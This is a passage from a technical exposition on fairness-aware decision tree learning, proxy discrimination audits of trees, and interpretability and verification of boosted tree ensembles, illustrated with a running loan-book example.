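An ordinary learner chooses to split on home ownership, while subtraction leads to the job split instead. As a stump, the job split classifies 62% of applicants correctly, compared with 65% for home ownership, but it removes a 60-point gap.

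The sensitive attribute itself always has the largest possible sensitive gain, so subtracting that gain from a split's score nearly always keeps the attribute out of the tree. An auditor can therefore infer very little about the data from the absence of a split on race in such a tree.

*Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues, 2021) describes another version, which divides the label gain by the sensitive gain. Home ownership then scores 0.25. The weakness of division is that a meaningless column has two tiny gains of similar size, so their ratio will often be above 1. The original work also tried adding the gains, which seems counterproductive because it favours splits that separate the groups. Adding makes more sense if someone changes the answers in certain leaves afterwards, since changing a leaf that contains mostly one group has a large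 effect on the gap.

Kamiran and colleagues also developed that kind of leaf relabelling. It repeatedly relabels the leaf whose change removes the most discrimination for each point of accuracy lost. In the loan tree, changing the non-owners' leaf from "refuse" to "approve" closes the gap and lowers accuracy from 65% to 60%.

Relabelling mattered more than the new split rule. On Adult, Kamiran and colleagues found that an ordinary tree that did not use sex at prediction time had 86.0% accuracy and a 16.7-point gap between men and women, compared with 19.5 points in the data. Changing the split criterion alone did not significantly reduce the gap, while relabelling leaves brought it to zero with reasonably high accuracy. They called the failure of the split criterion surprising and did not explain it. One likely reason is that penalising a useful feature only delays its use, since a tree that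 can keep growing may run out of better options and split on that feature lower down.

Raff and colleagues also subtract one gain from the other, after rescaling Gini impurity so that both gains run from 0 to 1. Their rule had a much stronger effect. On Adult, a single fair tree cut the gap between men and women from 35.6 points to 0.7, but accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.1%. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn 50,000 dollars or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about as accurate. Their forest of fair trees had a gap of exactly zero on Adult, and its predictions for similar people never differed. Both results were the same on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, where the forest's accuracy was 70%, exactly the share of good risks in the data, so both forests appear to have given everyone the same prediction.

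A penalty on the sensitive gain does not guarantee that the features these forests still use are unrelated to the sensitive attribute. In the German data, where the protected attribute was age, housing replaced the applicant's checking-account status as the most important feature under the fair rule. Yet Kamiran and colleagues name home ownership in the same dataset as a good predictor of age. On Adult, the most important feature under both rules was relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Importance here means total impurity reduction, and a split can reduce impurity without changing any decision.

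Pereira Barata and colleagues wanted a criterion with an adjustable weight on fairness that does not depend on one approval threshold. In the original loan tree, requiring a 50% chance of repayment creates a 60-point gap, while requiring 40% approves everyone. Their criterion, SCAFF, is based on how the model ranks people. One term measures how reliably it ranks people with the favourable label above the others, and a second measures how reliably it ranks one group above the other. The learner rewards the first term and penalises the second. Both run from 0.5 for a random order to 1 for perfect separation. On a bank marketing dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, SCAFF lowered the second term by 0.2 and predictive performance by 0.02.

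### From capital gain to age

Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, measure a split's fairness differently. Their fairness gain starts from Disc, the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes in the training data, and subtracts the weighted average of the differences that remain on each side:

$$FG=|\mathrm{Disc}|-w_0\,|\mathrm{Disc}_0|-w_1\,|\mathrm{Disc}_1|$$

This can reverse the assessment of a feature. In the loan book, the groups' repayment rates differ by 0.18 before the split on home ownership and are equal within each branch after it. Home ownership therefore has a fairness gain of 0.18, which happens to equal its sensitive gain, so FAHT credits home ownership with the same amount that subtraction takes away. FAHT's measure is based on the gap in recorded outcomes within each branch. It does not account for the different decisions the branches will receive, or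 for most of group B being in the refused branch.

The learner multiplies the fairness gain by the entropy gain on the label, except that when the fairness gain is exactly zero it uses the entropy gain alone. Oddly, this means a split with a tiny fairness gain can score far lower than one with none. The job split leaves the 18-point difference in repayment intact, so its fairness gain is zero and its score is its full entropy gain, 0.044. That beats home ownership, which scores 0.069 × 0.18, or about 0.012. But if random variation in the data gave the job split a fairness gain of 0.005, its score would drop to about 0.0002 and the learner would choose home ownership instead.

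*Online Decision Trees with Fairness* (Zhang and Zhao, 2020) removes the jump by multiplying the label gain by *e* raised to a multiple of the fairness gain, so a fairness gain of zero leaves the score unchanged. It also stops weighting branches by size, so the difference of 0.18 counts once on each side of the job split, and the split appears to double the discrimination.

FAHT is a Hoeffding tree, a kind that learns from a stream of records and sees each one only once. It makes a split when the best candidate's lead over the runner-up exceeds

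$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of cases seen at that leaf, *R* is the range of the score and *δ* is the accepted risk of error. With ordinary entropy gain, a range of 1 and a 5% risk, home ownership's lead of 0.044 over group membership would need about 760 applicants. The root of such a tree therefore depends on the earliest records.

On Adult, the ordinary Hoeffding tree had capital gain at its root and used it again at several later splits. FAHT put age at the root and used it again further down. With FAHT, the gap between men and women in predicted high incomes fell from 22.6 to 16.3 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.8%. On a larger census dataset, the gap fell from 6.8 to 3.2 points and accuracy from 95.1% to 94.3%. When Zhang and Ntoutsi used the split criterion of Kamiran and colleagues in a Hoeffding tree, the gap on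 Adult stayed at 22.6 points.

Zhang and Ntoutsi explain the new root by saying that men are more likely to have large capital gains, while income tends to rise with age for everyone. Their table of correlations gives this explanation little support, since sex has a correlation of −0.09 with age and −0.05 with capital gain. FAHT's rule favours splits that leave a smaller income gap inside the branches, regardless of how strongly the attribute correlates with sex. Age may do well under this rule because few young people of either sex earn over 50,000 dollars.

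The gap shrank mainly because the tree with the new root predicted high incomes for fewer men, which an auditor could not have learned from the change of root. The two trees' totals of women with a predicted high income differ by only 213 out of 16,192, or 1.3 percentage points, so at least 5 of the 6.3 points by which the gap fell must have come from the change in predictions for men.

### Two studies from 2025

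The learners above mostly fix the balance between accuracy and fairness in advance. *Exploring the Design Space of Fair Tree Learning Algorithms* (Stempel, Cerrato and Kramer, 2025) compares four ways of varying it. The first weights the label gain by 1 − *γ* and subtracts the sensitive gain weighted by *γ*. The second maximises the label gain among splits whose sensitive gain stays below a cap, and makes a leaf if there is none. The third, a new backtracking method, also uses a cap but revises earlier splits when it gets stuck. The fourth grows two separate trees, one to predict the label and one to avoid separating the groups, and averages their outputs.

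The experiments covered 50 settings of each method on Adult, COMPAS and a Dutch census dataset, and were repeated on 15 random divisions of the data. The main score combines ranking accuracy with the gap in favourable predictions over all the settings and cannot exceed 0.5.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch census | Distinct results from 50 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gains, one tree | 0.451 | 0.402 | 0.464 | 3 to 11 |
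| Cap on sensitive gain, one tree | 0.448 | 0.400 | 0.459 | 3 to 8 |
| Cap with backtracking, one tree | 0.220 | 0.430 | 0.455 | 2 to 5 |
| Two trees | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.463 | 4 to 24 |

No method was best on every dataset. Backtracking was significantly better on COMPAS but did badly on Adult, where its results also varied widely. It was so slow that Stempel and colleagues had to limit the tree sizes they tried.

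The last column matters more to someone reading the trees. Most changes in the fairness setting did not affect a single tree's results, but a small further change could then alter them sharply. In the loan example, with the weighted rule and only one split, home ownership stays at the root until *γ* reaches about 0.08. Beyond that, the job split replaces it and the approval gap drops directly from 60 points to zero. An auditor who sees only the final tree cannot tell whether it was close to such a switch, and should ask for the trees at neighbouring settings.

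Two trees allow finer adjustment because the user can change each tree's weight without refitting either one. Stempel and colleagues consider this easier to interpret, since the same two trees cover every setting. For any one person, however, a reader has to follow a path through each tree and average the results.

*Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (Peng, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) presents GroupCART, which fits up to 20 trees, each with a different balance between label gain and sensitive gain. It keeps the trees with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness on separate validation data and combines their predictions by vote. The table compares GroupCART with an ordinary CART tree. The parity gap is the difference between groups in favourable predictions, and the flip rate is the share of people whose prediction changes when their sensitive attribute is switched.

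| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy, CART → GroupCART | Parity gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 84% → 83% | 22 → 9 points | 17% → 0% |
| Adult, race | 84% → 83% | 9 → 6 points | 6% → 0% |
| COMPAS, race | 65% → 65% | 14 → 13 points | 21% → 0% |
| Bank marketing, age | 88% → 74% | 12 → 27 points | 2% → 0% |

The comparison behind the bank result, which looks like a serious failure, may not be valid. The precision and recall that Peng and colleagues report imply that about half the customers in GroupCART's test data took up the bank's offer, compared with about an eighth in CART's, so the two rows seem to come from different versions of the data. This also weakens the overall ranking. Peng and colleagues place GroupCART first in six of eight cases on a combined score, but it has the best average in only three cases, including the bank data.

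The flip rates of zero also need some care, because Peng and colleagues kept doubling the number of trees until the rate reached zero. The results do show that the method can remove direct use of an attribute with little loss of accuracy. On Adult, the gap between men and women also shrank by more than half. On COMPAS, switching a defendant's race no longer changed any prediction, but the gap between racial groups fell by only one point, and the other columns still accounted for almost all of it.

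## Finding proxies for a sensitive attribute inside a tree

GroupCART's trees for COMPAS didn't use race directly, yet the gap between racial groups barely narrowed. To explain the gap, an auditor has to find the parts of the tree that act as proxies for race. Sensitive gain helps, but it measures each split separately and doesn't show whether the split changes anyone's decision. A proxy can also be a combination of several splits, none of which looks suspicious alone.

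*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) replaces reading a model by eye with a search through every part of it. Its running example is a privacy case from 2012, when the American retailer Target drew criticism for using shopping histories to predict which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. A companion paper by the same five researchers, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the method to race and sex.

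Under one definition, a model uses a proxy if it contains an intermediate computation that is strongly associated with the sensitive attribute and influences the output. Even if a model's inputs could predict race very well, the model doesn't use a proxy for race if it never computes such a prediction or if the prediction doesn't affect its output.

### Proxy strength and influence

Let *X* be the output of one part of a tree and *Z* the sensitive attribute. The strength of *X* as a proxy for *Z* is their normalised mutual information:

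$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

*H*(*X*, *Z*) is the joint entropy of *X* and *Z*, and *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known. The strength is 1 if *X* and *Z* determine each other and 0 if they are independent.

Influence is the chance that the decision changes when another person's value replaces the output of that part. If *p* is the part and *r* is the rest of the tree, then for two randomly chosen people *x* and *x*′,

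$$\iota=\Pr\bigl[\,r(x,p(x))\neq r(x,p(x'))\,\bigr]$$

Take a tree with one split, which approves everyone who has a certain feature. The two groups are equal in size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other have the feature, as with home ownership in the loan book. Knowing a person's group leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the feature, and knowing the feature leaves 0.72 bits about the group. Together they have an entropy of 1.72 bits, so the strength is

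$$1-\frac{0.72+0.72}{1.72}\approx 0.16$$

Half of all people have the feature, so a random person's value differs from the applicant's half the time. The decision reverses whenever the values differ, so the influence is 0.5.

A strength of 0.16 looks small for a tree that approves one group four times as often as the other. Even with shares of 90% and 10%, the strength would be only 0.36. An auditor who chose a threshold of 0.5 because it seemed moderate would miss both cases.

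The formula also counts prediction in both directions. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A person's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex is a poor predictor of their locker number. With 50 lockers in each room, the number has a strength of only 0.15. A split that tests whether the number is above 50 has a strength of 1 if the rooms divide there. The measure suits trees well because it identifies the test that extracts the information from the column.

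### How the search works

The algorithm treats a tree as one long if-then-else expression. Its parts are the columns it uses, its tests, every subtree and the whole tree. For each part, the algorithm:

1. computes the part's output for every person in a dataset, including people who would never reach it in the tree;
2. cross-tabulates those outputs with the sensitive attribute and calculates the strength;
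3. puts a placeholder where the part was, fills it with other people's values and counts how often the decision changes;
4. reports the part if both its strength and its influence reach thresholds that the auditor has chosen.

If the same test appears in several places, the algorithm also tries replacing all the copies at once. Each report identifies the exact part of the tree, so the auditor can read it.

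A split's influence can't exceed the share of people who reach it, so splits deep in a tree usually have little influence. Trying every pair of people in the Adult dataset would take about 2.4 billion swaps, but about 18,400 random pairs are enough to estimate influence to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Because the search tests many parts of the tree, some will look like proxies by chance, so Datta and colleagues repeat the search on different divisions of the data and keep the parts that turn up often enough.

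A shallow tree has few parts, so searching it for proxies is quick. But in a forest, the number of combinations to search can double with each added tree. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) calls the original search "prohibitively expensive" for real-world models at scale.

The search finds every individual part that meets the thresholds, but it does not find a proxy made of many parts whose influences are weak individually and strong together.

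### Four ways to advertise to pregnant customers

Datta and colleagues take four small trees that a retailer might use as an example to explain why the search has to look inside the model. Prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion indicate that a customer is pregnant, while alcohol and camping gear indicate that she is not. Suppose that each customer buys exactly one of these four products, that all four are equally popular, and that the purchase perfectly reveals whether the customer is pregnant.

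| Tree | Root test | Pregnant customers who get baby advertisements | Other customers who get them | Strength of root test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Pregnant, according to pharmacy records? | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Inferred use | Bought vitamins or lotion? | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| No use | Bought vitamins or alcohol? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Masked use | Bought vitamins or lotion? | 50% | 50% | 1 |

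In the masked case the retailer hides what it is doing by also sending baby advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and who ignore advertisements anyway. For the rates to come out exactly equal, it must leave out the pregnant customers who ignore them. If half of each group reads advertisements, this tree does it:

```
bought vitamins or lotion?   (root)
   yes -> reads advertisements?
             yes -> baby products
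             no  -> other products
   no  -> reads advertisements?
             yes -> other products
             no  -> baby products
```

Every pregnant customer who reads advertisements gets the baby products, and no other reader does, yet a comparison of the advertisements sent to the two groups would show no difference. The search reports the root, which has a strength of 1 and an influence of 0.5. The companion paper describes a similar case, in which a bank lends by zip code and hides it by also making offers to people with little interest in a loan.

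This is the strongest case for looking inside a model, because the tree with no proxy use and the masked tree have identical outcomes for each group. An outsider could still detect the proxy use by comparing pregnant and other customers among those who read advertisements, but would have to think of checking that subgroup. Someone who can inspect the tree can identify the subgroup from its tests.

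### Why no definition does everything

It would be better to define proxy use by what a model does, regardless of how someone has written it down. Datta and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the definition is to have four properties that all sound reasonable:

- Explicit use: a model has proxy use if the sensitive attribute is an input and can change the output.
- Preprocessing: a model with proxy use still has it after someone replaces one input with a calculation that always gives the same value.
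- Dummy: adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- Independence: a model has no proxy use if its inputs carry no information about the attribute.

The proof needs three yes-or-no values. Let *Z* be a person's sex, *X* a coin toss and *Y* = *X* ⊕ *Z*, where ⊕ gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match. Consider a model that takes *Y* and *Z* as inputs and outputs *Y* ⊕ *Z*. Changing *Z* changes the output, so by explicit use the model has proxy use of sex. Adding the coin toss as an unused input makes no difference, by the dummy property. By preprocessing, the model still has proxy use after *X* ⊕ *Z* replaces *Y*, which turns the output into

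$$X\oplus Z\oplus Z=X$$

Sex now has no effect, so we can remove it by the dummy property. The remaining model outputs a coin toss. The first three properties imply that this model still has proxy use, but independence implies that it has none.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by examining how the model is written. The expression *X* ⊕ *Z* ⊕ *Z* contains *Z* and *X* does not, so the two can be judged differently even though they always give the same output.

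The price is that two equivalent trees can receive different verdicts too. Suppose the retailer's data have a separate yes-or-no column for each product, and someone rewrites the masked tree like this:

```
bought vitamins?   (root)
   yes -> reads advertisements?  (yes -> baby products, no -> other products)
   no  -> bought lotion?
             yes -> reads advertisements?  (yes -> baby products, no -> other products)
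             no  -> reads advertisements?  (yes -> other products, no -> baby products)
```

Every customer gets the same advertisement as before, but no single part of this tree now separates pregnant customers from the rest. The vitamins test picks out only half of the pregnant customers and has a strength of 0.21. The lotion test has the same strength, and every other part has a strength of zero. In the harmless tree that tests for vitamins or alcohol, the vitamins column also has a strength of 0.21, and its influence is about 0.31 in both trees. The search therefore gives the rewritten masked tree and the harmless tree the same highest scores.

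The problem can arise even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because analysts often give each category its own column and many tree learners test one column at a time. An auditor can guard against it by running the search and also counting the group members on each branch. In the rewritten tree, each of the three branches leading to the question about advertisements contains either only pregnant customers or only customers who are not pregnant.

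Yeom and colleagues remove part of this dependence for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum. They let any fraction of each term count towards a proxy, so the order of the terms doesn't matter and an optimisation program can search all combinations of fractions at once. A tree's nested tests don't form a sum like this.

Sonna and Grastien (2025) prove in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* that, if a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision for every real person even though only one is biased by the usual test for direct use of a sensitive attribute, which is whether changing the attribute changes the decision. For example, the German credit data contain no single women borrowing to buy a car. A model that approves single car buyers and one that approves single male car buyers therefore treat everyone in the data alike,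 but only the second would change its decision if a single male car buyer's recorded sex were changed.

Sonna and Grastien propose examining the smallest sets of facts that guarantee a decision. If every real person who fits such a set has the same sex, they count the set as a proxy for sex even though it doesn't mention sex. This method removes the difference between the two models, but its results depend heavily on who counts as a real person. The rule in the example reflects a gap in one dataset, since single women do buy cars on credit.

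### Proxies in trained trees

Datta and colleagues trained an income tree on Adult without the marital-status column and looked for proxies for marital status. The strongest one used the relationship column, which is essentially a more detailed version of marital status. When they removed that column and retrained, the new tree contained another proxy, which combined being 31 or younger, being of one particular sex and having capital losses of at most $1,882.50. Its strength and influence were both 0.1. Removing columns one at a time can take a long time, and each removal may reduce accuracy.

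They also trained a small random forest, a decision tree and a logistic regression of similar size on Adult. The same test on relationship appeared in all three trees of the forest, a case where replacing copies together matters.

Their other case studies, and one from the companion paper, show how varied the proxies can be.

| Data and purpose of the model | Sensitive attribute | Proxy found | The researchers' view |
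|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 survey of Indonesian women, contraceptive advertising | Religion | Low education | Potentially concerning |
| About 700 Portuguese school students, predicting poor grades | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable |
| US family survey, finding people with student loans for credit-card advertising | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
| The same survey, finding people who already have credit cards | Health | Income of 33,315 dollars or less | Justifiable |
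| 125 Japanese credit applicants | Sex | Having no job | Possibly a business necessity |

The Indonesian case shows why the auditor should look at the smaller parts of each expression the search reports. The search first picked out a subtree predicting that women under 31 with little education and fewer than four children would not use contraception. The education test alone was more closely associated with religion and had nearly as much influence. In the student data, the larger expression included the father's education, but study time alone had more influence and was almost as strongly associated with drinking. Datta and colleagues say they would have worried more if the father's education had been the proxy.

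The companion paper also looks for a real counterpart to the masked tree, using data from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven. The tree splits on whether the candidate is applying to be a lieutenant or a captain and then applies the promotion rule. The whole tree has a strength of 0.044 as a proxy for minority status, while its two subtrees have strengths of 0.051 and 0.060. No candidate who met the rule for lieutenant was from a minority. The higher strengths of the subtrees fit the argument, but differences this small among 118 people are weak evidence that the whole tree masked much.

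### Repairing the tree

When an auditor objects to a proxy, a second algorithm edits the tree without retraining it. It tries replacing the reported part, or a smaller part inside it, with a constant. If the part is a test, it also tries replacing the branches below that test. For a subtree, the best constant is the most common outcome among the people who reach it. The algorithm discards any edit that leaves both strength and influence above their thresholds, picks the remaining edit that reduces accuracy the least, and searches again. Each repair makes the tree smaller, so the process must end.

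A repair may weaken a proxy without removing its test from the tree. In the companion paper, an Adult tree trained without the sex column tested relationship at its root. Relationship served as a proxy for sex because its values include "husband" and "wife". The repair left the root in place and replaced a test on years of education further down. This made the root's two branches differ less, so the root had much less influence, and the whole tree's association with sex also fell. An auditor who checked only whether the relationship test was gone would have thought the repair had failed.

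To measure how much repair changes a tree's predictions, Datta and colleagues trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their drinking, then inserted the drinking tree at random places in the grades tree. The search found it every time. The share of predictions that stayed the same after repair fell linearly as the inserted proxy's influence rose, so removing a minor proxy changed few decisions. This share measures agreement with the unrepaired tree, not accuracy on the students' real grades. Some repairs changed no predictions because the software had left redundant splits in the tree.

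### Who decides whether a proxy is justified

Datta and colleagues leave it to a person or committee to decide whether a proxy is wrong, since neither strength nor influence settles that. Whoever decides should know the law and the ethics of the case. Datta and colleagues suggest reviewing proxies with both high strength and high influence first. The repair algorithm changes only the proxies that the reviewers reject.

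Tschantz gives an example of proxy use that it would make little sense to object to. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia relies on it heavily, so the model's use of the test would meet the definition of proxy use, although the test is obviously relevant to the disease. Tschantz also warns of "proxy fishing", since almost any feature has some association with race and a determined auditor can call most of them proxies.

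Yeom and colleagues let the auditor name one input whose use is justified and then search for proxies that don't depend on it. In one of their two policing datasets, the strongest proxy found this way was much weaker than the strongest overall. The discussion could then focus on whether using that input was justified.

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that using a model can be direct discrimination under European Union law if the model treats someone worse because of a criterion with an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic. Showing that the proxy was useful is then generally no defence. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule was discriminatory because only men had to pay between the ages of 60 and 64.

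Weerts and colleagues think "husband" and "wife" in the Adult dataset would almost certainly count as inextricable links to sex. They doubt that being from Laos would count as such a link to race, although all 23 people from Laos in it have the same recorded race. A link can also come from a combination of criteria. If a school once admitted only boys, having attended it and being above a certain age may together identify only men. Two splits on one path of a tree can form this kind of combination, and an auditor who looks at each split separately might miss it.

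Regulators have begun to ask for such checks. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggests that policymakers may expect companies to find and remove strong proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a draft Colorado insurance rule that compares the coefficients of two pricing models and treats a shift as evidence that a variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. New York requires insurers to show that the characteristics they use don't serve as proxies in ways that may lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination. A tree has no coefficients to compare, so an insurer that used one would need another method, such as the search or a test of how well the tree's variables predict the protected attribute. Good prediction would show only that the variables could serve as a proxy.

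### Proxies that matter for only a few people

Mutual information averages over everyone, so it can be low for a feature that reveals the group of a small number of people. Suppose 1% of applicants pass a certain test and all of them belong to group B, which makes up half the population. Passing the test identifies their group with certainty, but the test's proxy strength is only about 0.009.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a measure for such cases. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, divides a feature's values into regions and finds the region with the highest share of the group. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold *T*, which depends on the group's share of the population, π, and on a chosen strength of evidence *B*:

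$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

*B* is the factor by which the odds of belonging to the group must rise. With *B* = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and about 83% for one that makes up a fifth. In simulated data where group members clustered in one range of values, the highest share reached 0.91 while the ordinary correlation was only 0.02.

On the Adult dataset, Sharma's test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. It also flagged China, India and Vietnam as proxies for the category "Asian-Pacific Islander". Mutual information with that category was higher for the United States than for any of those countries, because so many more people in the data come from there.

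The same calculation works on the branches of a tree, since each branch is a region. In the one-split example, 80% of the people with the feature belong to a group that makes up half the population, so the odds of belonging to that group rise fourfold. That is well short of 19, even though the tree produces a 60-point gap. Sharma's test also doesn't measure whether the model uses the feature, and small branches can have a high share of one group by chance. An auditor would do better to report its result alongside strength and influence than in place of them.

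Sharma also suggests adjusting a proxy's values using the other features, instead of deleting the proxy. In Californian census data, low education was a weak proxy for people whose recorded race was "some other race". One adjustment reduced the highest group share from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of what education added to the model's ability to rank people by income. However, a tree split on "adjusted education" is much harder to interpret than a split on education.

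Neurons in a neural network, unlike splits in a tree, are not labelled with feature names. *FairLint-DL* (2026) trains a small network on the data, forces individual neurons on or off and measures how this changes the network's dependence on the protected attribute. This resembles the influence test, but the auditor still has to work out what an influential neuron represents.

### An honest owner and the right data

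Datta and colleagues assume that the model's owner provides the real model and accurate data and doesn't try to evade their search, so the search offers little protection against deliberate concealment. Evasion might take little effort, as the rewritten advertising tree shows.

The data must also include the sensitive attribute, which many companies don't collect. Datta and colleagues suggest inferring it for the audit and argue that this is ethically different from using it to make decisions. But *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that audits based on inferred race can hide real disparities or produce false ones, because errors in the inference follow geographic and socioeconomic patterns. This is a particular danger when searching a tree for proxies. If the auditor inferred race from people's addresses, a split on postcode will look like a strong proxy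 for race partly because of that inference.

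## From single trees to the whole boosted model

A boosted model of 100 trees of depth three can have 700 splits and 800 leaves. An auditor who spends about a minute on each tree could read them all in under two hours and still not know whom the model refuses. The model bases its decision on the sum of all the trees' outputs, so the effect of a split on race or sex depends on what the other 99 trees add.

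### Three stumps that change each other's effect

In the earlier loan book, 80% of group A and 20% of group B own homes, and half the people in every subgroup have held a job for over two years. Suppose a model's first stump adds 0.3 to scores in group A and subtracts 0.3 from scores in group B. Its second stump adds 0.5 for homeowners and subtracts 0.5 for everyone else. The model approves any score above zero. The table shows the results of four choices for the third stump.

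| Third stump | Whom the whole model approves | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Home owners | 80% | 20% |
| −0.3 for group A, +0.3 for group B | Home owners | 80% | 20% |
| +0.3 for group A, −0.3 for group B | Group A | 100% | 0% |
| +0.3 for a job held over two years, −0.3 otherwise | Anyone with at least two of: group A, a home, a long-held job | 90% | 10% |

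With only two stumps, the split on group changes everyone's score but doesn't change any decisions, because home ownership has a larger effect. In the second row, the two splits on group cancel exactly. In the third row, they add up to 0.6, which outweighs home ownership, so group membership decides every case.

The first stump is identical in all four models. The effect in the last row is the hardest to spot by reading the stumps, because the third stump doesn't test group but makes the first stump matter for people who have a home or a long-held job but not both.

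### One curve per feature

An auditor can deal with stumps by sorting them by feature and adding up those that test the same one. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, extend this to deeper trees by rewriting the whole model as

$$F(x)=\mu+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)+\dots$$

Each *f*ⱼ is a stepped curve showing how the score changes with one feature, and each *f*ⱼₖ is a table showing how it changes with two features together. A model built from boosted stumps has only curves, so 1,000 stumps on Adult's 14 attributes reduce to at most 14 curves. The curve for a two-valued attribute such as group is two numbers.

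A path in a tree of depth *d* tests at most *d* different features, so no term involves more than *d* features. With 14 attributes, trees of depth two allow up to 105 terms, all curves or tables, and trees of depth three allow up to 469.

Sorting the leaves by the features on their paths is only a first step, because it can hide an effect. The earlier loan tree, for example, approves all owners (a score of +1), approves non-owners in group A (+1) and refuses non-owners in group B (−1). The owners' leaf goes into the curve for home ownership and the other two go into the table for home ownership and group, so group membership gets no curve of its own.

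Yang and colleagues therefore apply purification, which repeatedly moves the average of each row and column out of the table and into the curves until every row and column averages zero. If all four combinations count equally, the curve for group membership is now +0.5 for group A and −0.5 for group B. The remaining table cancels that difference among owners and doubles it among non-owners. The predictions are unchanged, but the auditor can now see both the average effect of group membership and where it applies.

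Yang and colleagues also allow averages to be weighted by how common each combination is in the data. With this weighting, the curves depend on the population as well as the trees, so two lenders with the same model but different customers would get different curves. Yang and colleagues stop at depth three because tables for four or more features become too large to handle.

### Checking every possible applicant

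If the curve for sex is flat in a model made of stumps, sex cannot directly change any decision. If the curve has a step, the auditor must check whether anyone's score is close enough to the threshold for the step to change the decision. Checking one applicant takes a few additions, but checking every possible applicant means searching for a combination of other values whose total falls in a narrow range, similar to the problem of picking numbers from a list to reach a given sum. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a chosen feature can change an ensemble's prediction is NP-hard even for trees of depth one.

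With deeper trees, even questions about one applicant become computationally hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the four questions from the earlier comparison of trees and neural networks for ensembles that vote, and finds that all four fall into the same complexity classes as for ReLU networks. By this measure, combining trees removes all of a single tree's computational advantage over neural networks.

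Making each tree smaller does not generally make the audit easier, since the hardness results hold even for trees of a fixed size. Stumps are an exception for some questions about one applicant. For example, to check whether certain feature values guarantee the model's decision, an auditor can set every other feature to the value on its curve that counts most against that decision, then add up the contributions and see whether the decision changes.

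Having fewer trees does help. For most of the questions, Bassan and colleagues give methods whose running time grows roughly as *m*ᵏ, where *m* is the number of leaves in each tree and *k* is the number of trees. Three trees with eight leaves each have 512 combinations of leaves, while 100 such trees have about 10⁹⁰. Three trees of 32 leaves and twelve trees of eight leaves both have 96 leaves in total, but the first model has about 33,000 combinations and the second about 69 billion. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deeper trees over many shallow ones. This suits auditors who use a solver better than those who read the trees themselves, since people find trees with many leaves harder to read.

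These are again worst cases, and solvers do much better in practice. Varshney and colleagues analysed ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth eight. They also directed their search toward examples close to the training data, because earlier tools often returned combinations of features that no real person would have. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) describes a check similar to comparing pairs of leaves in a single tree. The check divides the possible cases into boxes where the whole ensemble gives the same answer, then looks for two boxes with different answers that overlap on every feature except the sensitive one.

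One such pair proves that the model uses the sensitive feature directly, but doesn't show how widespread that use is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions where changing the sensitive feature moves the summed score by more than a chosen threshold. In the paper's small example, two trees divide the cases into nine regions. Changing the sensitive feature moves a case from a region that scores −15 to one that scores 70. This difference of 85 exceeds a threshold of 80, so both regions are counted, and the result is two out of nine.

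Their tool finished 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within half an hour each, on models with 10 to 100 trees of depth three to six, while the best competing tool finished 721. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a model to be sensitive on no more than 1% of the input space. But a region counts the same whether it contains thousands of applicants or none, so a lender could pass while treating a large share of its customers differently by sex.

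### How the root's meaning changes between rounds

The root of the first tree shows which feature best separates the recorded outcomes. Later roots show which feature best separates the earlier trees' errors, and this can be a very different feature.

Suppose AdaBoost first fits a stump on home ownership to the 1,000 loans, then raises the weights of the 350 people the stump misclassifies. The table shows the repayment rates before and after the reweighting, for the original loan book and for the version in which group B repays more often than group A among both owners and non-owners.

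| Loan book | Repayment in groups A and B, first round | Second round, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Home ownership explains the whole difference between groups | 69% and 51% | 61% and 61% |
| Group B repays more among both owners and non-owners | 60% and 60% | 51% and 70% |

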